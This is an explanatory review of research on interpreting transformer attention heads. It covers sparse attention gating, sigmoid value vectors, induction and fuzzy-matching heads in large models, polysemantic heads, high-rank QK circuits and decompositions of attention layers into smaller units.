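Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from trained models and reduced the number of token pairs that each head connects. They gave every pair a gate $G_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j\le i} G_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad P(G_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i^T k_j}}$$

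Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the loss near a chosen target. If a head gives three tokens the weights 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 and only the first gate is open, it moves only $0.79\,v_1$. If every gate is closed, the head moves nothing, so it no longer needs a resting position.

The gates also give attention scores a meaningful zero, because raising all of a destination's scores by the same amount now makes every gate more likely to open. But sources still compete for attention, because a token with a closed gate keeps its share of the softmax.

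After this training, GPT-2 small used only 0.22% of its possible connections, or fewer than ten per head for the 64-token texts in the experiment. OLMo-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, used 0.44%. Draye and colleagues describe performance as preserved, though they allowed the loss to rise slightly, from 3.48 to a target of 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo.

Circuit size was measured as the number of heads that account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. On a task of repeating a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads, compared with 61 for the original. On other standard tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The reduction in heads is more informative because training directly penalised connections but not heads.

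The team also studied how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". They used a cross-layer transcoder, which learns features that reproduce the outputs of MLP layers. Five heads accounted for 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer, compared with more than 40 in the original model. All five appeared to work in parallel, but this may be an artifact of the transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that such transcoders can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps.

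The drop from 61 heads to nine suggests that the extra training reorganised the computation. The nine heads explain the new model, but we would need separate evidence to show that they also explain the original one.

### Keeping values between 0 and 1

Mark Oskin's *Legible-by-Construction* leaves queries and keys alone and passes each value through a sigmoid, a function whose output lies between 0 and 1:

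$$v_j = \sigma(W_V x_j)$$

Putting a non-linear function between $W_V$ and $W_O$ is meant to make each entry of the value vector indicate whether some feature is present at that token. The two matrices then no longer merge into one matrix $W_{OV}$. Rotating the value vectors also changes the model, so their individual entries can have a fixed meaning.

Training adds two penalties, one that pushes values towards 0 and another that pushes them towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer. In an ordinary head, the model could avoid the first penalty by shrinking its values and enlarging $W_O$. Oskin also tried a version that combines pairs of features. If A has the value 0.9 and B has 0.2, "A and B" gets 0.18 and "A but not B" gets 0.72.

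The main measure is the share of "selective" value channels, which vary with the text and are within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on more than half of all tokens. Between 38% and 62% of channels qualified, depending on the design. A channel that switched fully on at a random 1% of tokens would qualify, so a channel can be selective without meaning anything. When Oskin examined selective channels, about half had a clear theme, such as business or abstract concepts.

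Most versions scored close to an ordinary model on language tests, but each result comes from a single training run. When predicting the last word of a passage, the ordinary model was right 25.4% of the time. Using sigmoid values in every head lowered this to 21.4–23.1%, depending on the penalties.

Oskin then combined the Boolean values with a redesigned MLP layer. After one pass through the training data, the two main versions had perplexities (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 110 and 116 on this test, compared with 109 for the ordinary model. After a second pass, their perplexities were 95 and 98, compared with 78. Oskin still describes the models as equal within the noise of single runs, but the widening gap could be a real drop in performance that appears with longer training.

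Attention in the combined model was also less readable. Only 30–35% of value channels were selective, and most of those were in the deeper layers. The method leaves the QK circuit unchanged, so it does not address why a head attends where it does.

### What happens to the cost in larger models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in a sparse model's weights prevent this. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match dense ones in efficiency, and they rule out using the method to interpret a whole frontier model. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, or to study a large model on a narrow but important set of tasks.

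In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers says weight sparsity comes at a "terrible cost", accepted because it is a simple way to rule out interference weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that it is still difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a related method that allows only a few MLP neurons to be active at once. In its experiments, a moderate increase in width could make up for extreme sparsity, but the method does not simplify attention.

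Sparse post-training takes much less compute because it starts from a finished model. For OLMo-7B, Draye and colleagues could train small additions to the weights instead of retraining all of them. They used cross-layer transcoders to explain the result only for GPT-2, because training one for OLMo-7B would have taken too much compute.

Sigmoid values add no weights and little computation, but they can make training unstable. A model with sigmoid values in nine of its 12 heads per layer failed to train, but models with six or all 12 trained successfully. In two layers of the failed model, the three ordinary heads wrote vectors 100 to 200 times as large as those of the other nine. Oskin has not tested the method on larger models.

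More efficient training would not keep the explanations short. Gao and colleagues expect that, even under optimistic assumptions, complex behaviour in more capable models would involve extremely large circuits, which people might need automated tools to understand. They add that some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

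## Do the same difficulties appear in large language models?

Developers train most large models without any of these restrictions, so researchers have to study whatever heads training produces. Induction heads are the structure from toy transformers that most clearly carries over to large models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers, from small attention-only models to large ones with MLP layers. The large models were too complicated for the weight analysis that had worked on two-layer models, so the team defined an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens.

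Induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period when the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too. They proposed that these heads are responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size. They rated the evidence for this as strong and causal only for small attention-only models, and as mainly correlational for large models.

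More recent tests on larger models are causal but narrower. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) removed small groups of heads from models with up to seven billion parameters. In every model, three to six heads were necessary for induction, and removing the same number of other heads from the same layers did much less damage. However, the three largest models had an induction accuracy of only 1% to 4.8% before Xu removed anything. The result identifies the heads behind a weak ability on an artificial test, but it does not show that they account for most of the in-context learning.

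### Induction on sounds and meanings

Olsson and colleagues also suspected that induction heads in larger models match tokens that are merely similar, such as a word and its translation, but could not show how. Luger and colleagues traced a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a poem, one head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. When they split the attention score into pairs of features, the leading pair consisted of a query feature for an "ee" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as in literal induction.

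All the fuzziness is therefore in the QK circuit. Other heads in Haiku match antonyms, kinship terms, words in different languages, or the first items of two lists. Literal heads are more common in early layers, and fuzzy heads are more common in the middle of the model. A score that counts only repeated tokens is too low for fuzzy heads, so a search based on the toy-model definition will miss some of them.

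Where induction heads form may also depend on the architecture. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a model that computes its keys and values from one shared, compressed vector. All five induction heads detected in that model were in a single layer, whereas Haiku has them throughout its layers.

### One head, examined in four steps

Anthropic researchers already knew one early-layer head in Haiku for its part in measuring the width of a line of text. It attends from a line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues then looked at what the same head does on ordinary text:

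1. They read the texts on which the head attends most strongly. Besides line breaks, two other behaviours stood out. The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends between the parts of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret".
2. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs at the token pairs where it moves the most, and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to each set. PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the first few directions separated the behaviours into distinct clusters.
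3. They split individual attention scores into pairs of features. For a year, the feature for the token "1" in the key interacted with the feature for the three-digit ending in the query. The same tool can split the head's output into pairs of features, one at the source and one at the destination.
4. They kept a prompt fixed and changed only the year. The head attended strongly for 1000 to 1986 and not for 1987 to 1999.

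Nothing in the first three steps pointed to the cutoff. Each attribution explains one year, so even many of them don't give a rule for untested years. Only 13 of the 1,000 years break the apparent rule, and a random test of 100 years would miss all 13 about a quarter of the time. Luger and colleagues found the limit because they could test every case, which is rarely possible for a behaviour that involves more than a three-digit number.

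The PCA step is also only a source of hypotheses. Clusters can differ along directions that hardly affect the attention score, and two behaviours can overlap in the first few directions but separate in a later one. Here the clusters agree with what the tokens show, and most of the examples fit one of the three behaviours, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. A stricter test, which nobody has yet done for the line-width head, would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original.

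The same difficulties probably appear in large language models. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) found a head in Llama 3.2 1B with one pair of singular vectors for holiday words, such as "pumpkin" and "Halloween", and other pairs that locate positions.

### A head that may do one broad task

Another head in Haiku attends to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions and copies that answer's label, so it had looked like a specialist in such questions. But on ordinary text, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and PCA gave one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

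Feature attributions were more informative. In a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task, and a dialogue between two speakers, the OV circuit copied whatever the head attended to. The QK circuit matched a feature for content that the model had marked as relevant with a feature for being about to produce that content. But the features were different in each case. For instance, the multiple-choice query feature was never active together with the sentiment key feature.

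To test whether the head does one thing or many things that happen to have the same form, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The closest ones also marked relevant content of some kind. They were almost at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream, but the key weights brought them together. When the researchers ran the same check on a year feature in the line-width head, the closest matches were all about years.

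The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, general task, but they are not fully convinced, and their evidence comes from only a handful of examples. They also lack a description of the task that is precise enough to test. "Attends to relevant content" would fit almost any attention pattern that seems reasonable to a person, so a reader can't use it to predict where the head will attend in a new text.

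### A head that attends to what does not belong

A mid-layer head had the opposite problem, with behaviour that was clear in artificial sentences but unclear elsewhere. It attended mostly between tokens for places, people and teams. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. Luger and colleagues therefore wrote lists with one item that didn't fit. The head attended from "Madrid" to "Messi", who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to "Modrić", who did.

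They then generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. Picking a city at random would give 20%.

After the researchers subtracted the averages, a country's query had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a positive cosine, 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign. Low scores for the country's own cities are enough to direct attention to the foreign city, so the head does not need to detect it. For example, if four of the country's own cities each score −3 and the foreign city scores 0, the softmax gives the foreign city 83% of the attention among the five.

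In ordinary text, this explanation covers only part of what the head does. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and in others all the places were in the same region. In one puzzling case, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". Feature attributions showed that the position of "a" held a feature for Zambia, which an earlier head had put there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity earlier in the text. This is K-composition, as in a two-layer toy model, and it means that the attention pattern cannot be understood from the tokens alone.

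Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, as the account predicts. With the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27. This is well above the figure for Zambia but far below 0.87, so something about Ivory Coast in particular must matter too.

These studies explain one pair of tokens at a time. Luger and colleagues point out that this approach would miss any rule that depends on competition between sources, such as "attend to A if it is there, and otherwise to B". Shlegeris's objection to reading single scores applies to Haiku as much as to a one-layer model, and nobody knows how often Haiku's heads use such rules.

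### Why high rank is a separate problem

Polysemanticity and superposition both mean that a head is the wrong unit to study. Researchers could solve both problems by finding better units, but Luger and colleagues argue that even the right unit may be hard to understand if it has high rank, meaning that it uses many independent directions at once.

A simple case shows why. Take a head whose only task is to attend to earlier copies of the present token, in a vocabulary of 64 tokens whose embeddings $e_k$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Its QK matrix could be

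$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} e_k e_k^T .$$

This head's only behaviour is to attend to copies of the present token, and no other head is involved. Yet its query-key matrix has rank 64, and the best rank-1 approximation accounts for only 1/64 of the sum of its squared entries. The matrix can be written as a sum of 64 terms, one for each of 64 orthogonal directions, but no single term describes the head's behaviour. Any other 64 orthogonal directions in the same space would give the same matrix, so the matrix alone doesn't show which directions stand for tokens.

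MLP layers are easier to interpret in this respect, because each neuron reads one direction and writes one direction, and a transcoder can replace the layer with more neurons of the same kind. An attention score, however, compares two positions along up to $d_\text{head}$ directions. Luger and colleagues think that most units of attention might need only two to six directions, and researchers have interpreted features in that range before, but that some units may need nearly all $d_\text{head}$. The answer-selection head might be one of these, though they say they are far from fully describing it.

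### What happens when a layer is split into single directions

Researchers have tried three main ways to replace a whole attention layer with smaller units. They differ in where the attention comes from, but in all of them each unit writes along only one direction:

| Method | Source of the attention pattern | What a unit represents |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | the original heads, before the autoencoder is applied | a direction in the layer's combined output |
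| Multitoken transcoder | a fixed mix of the original heads' patterns for each unit | a feature read at the source and written at the destination |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention | newly trained QK circuits, each shared by a group of units | a small head that moves one number |

An autoencoder is not trained to identify which head produced a feature, and each head's share of a feature can change from one text to the next. In a multitoken transcoder, these shares are constant across texts, and some can be negative. Jermyn and colleagues often saw features that attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single softmax head can do.

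Low-Rank Sparse Attention, the method that He and colleagues used to split heads into thousands of small ones, also learns where to attend. In 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, an automated test rated its units more interpretable than autoencoder features six times and less interpretable three times; the other 15 were ties. But most of its units were never active. Early attempts to find units that compose through queries or keys failed, so the method has not yet recovered the two-step circuit behind induction.

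Giving each unit a single output direction helps with polysemantic heads. The line-width head could write its three behaviours along different directions, and separate units could then represent them. But a behaviour that needs many directions is split among many units, because each unit can add only more or less of one fixed vector and so can't copy whatever word it finds. He and colleagues' list for Pythia-160M, for example, has separate induction units for "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian. Each label is easy to understand, but a reader has to notice that they all belong to one general behaviour. Jermyn and colleagues' induction features split in a similar way, and several had almost identical mixes of heads.

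It isn't always clear whether a split comes from the method or the model. For the prompt "36+62=" in Llama 3.1 8B, three units fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. The method could have split a single copying operation into three, but earlier research found similar overlapping rules in the model's neurons, so the model may really handle numbers this way.

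### Has anyone found attention superposition in a real model?

Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence" of attention superposition in April 2025. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, wrote that they suspected it but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". The two statements are compatible because the earlier evidence was a statistical comparison between two kinds of transcoder, while Luger and colleagues want to see a particular behaviour that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together.

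The shared units that He and colleagues report don't meet this standard on the evidence so far. For example, the two heads behind their "you" unit are each recognisable as an induction head. Luger and colleagues exclude Haiku's line-breaking heads for the same reason.

The most detailed evidence of sharing comes from a much smaller language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied Goodfire's method for splitting weights to a model with four layers and six heads per layer. The method writes the query weights of all the heads in a layer as a sum of simple pieces:

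$$W_Q^h \approx \sum_c u_c^h\, v_c^T$$

Each piece $c$ reads one direction $v_c$ from the residual stream and writes a different vector $u_c^h$ into the query of each head $h$, so one piece can affect every head. The key weights split the same way.

In the second layer, one head looks like an ordinary previous-token head, but several others also put a lot of attention on the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to one query piece and one key piece, both active at nearly every token. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had strongly attended to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. The heads' OV circuits used non-overlapping subspaces, which suggests that their attention has a shared cause but that they move different information.

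The split only approximates the model. When the researchers kept only the pieces their method marked as relevant to each token, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The removal experiment is still good causal evidence that the heads share a computation. Bushnaq and colleagues do not call this superposition, because they reserve that term for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over. It is also not the example Luger and colleagues asked for, since anyone looking at the main head alone would already have recognised what that head does.
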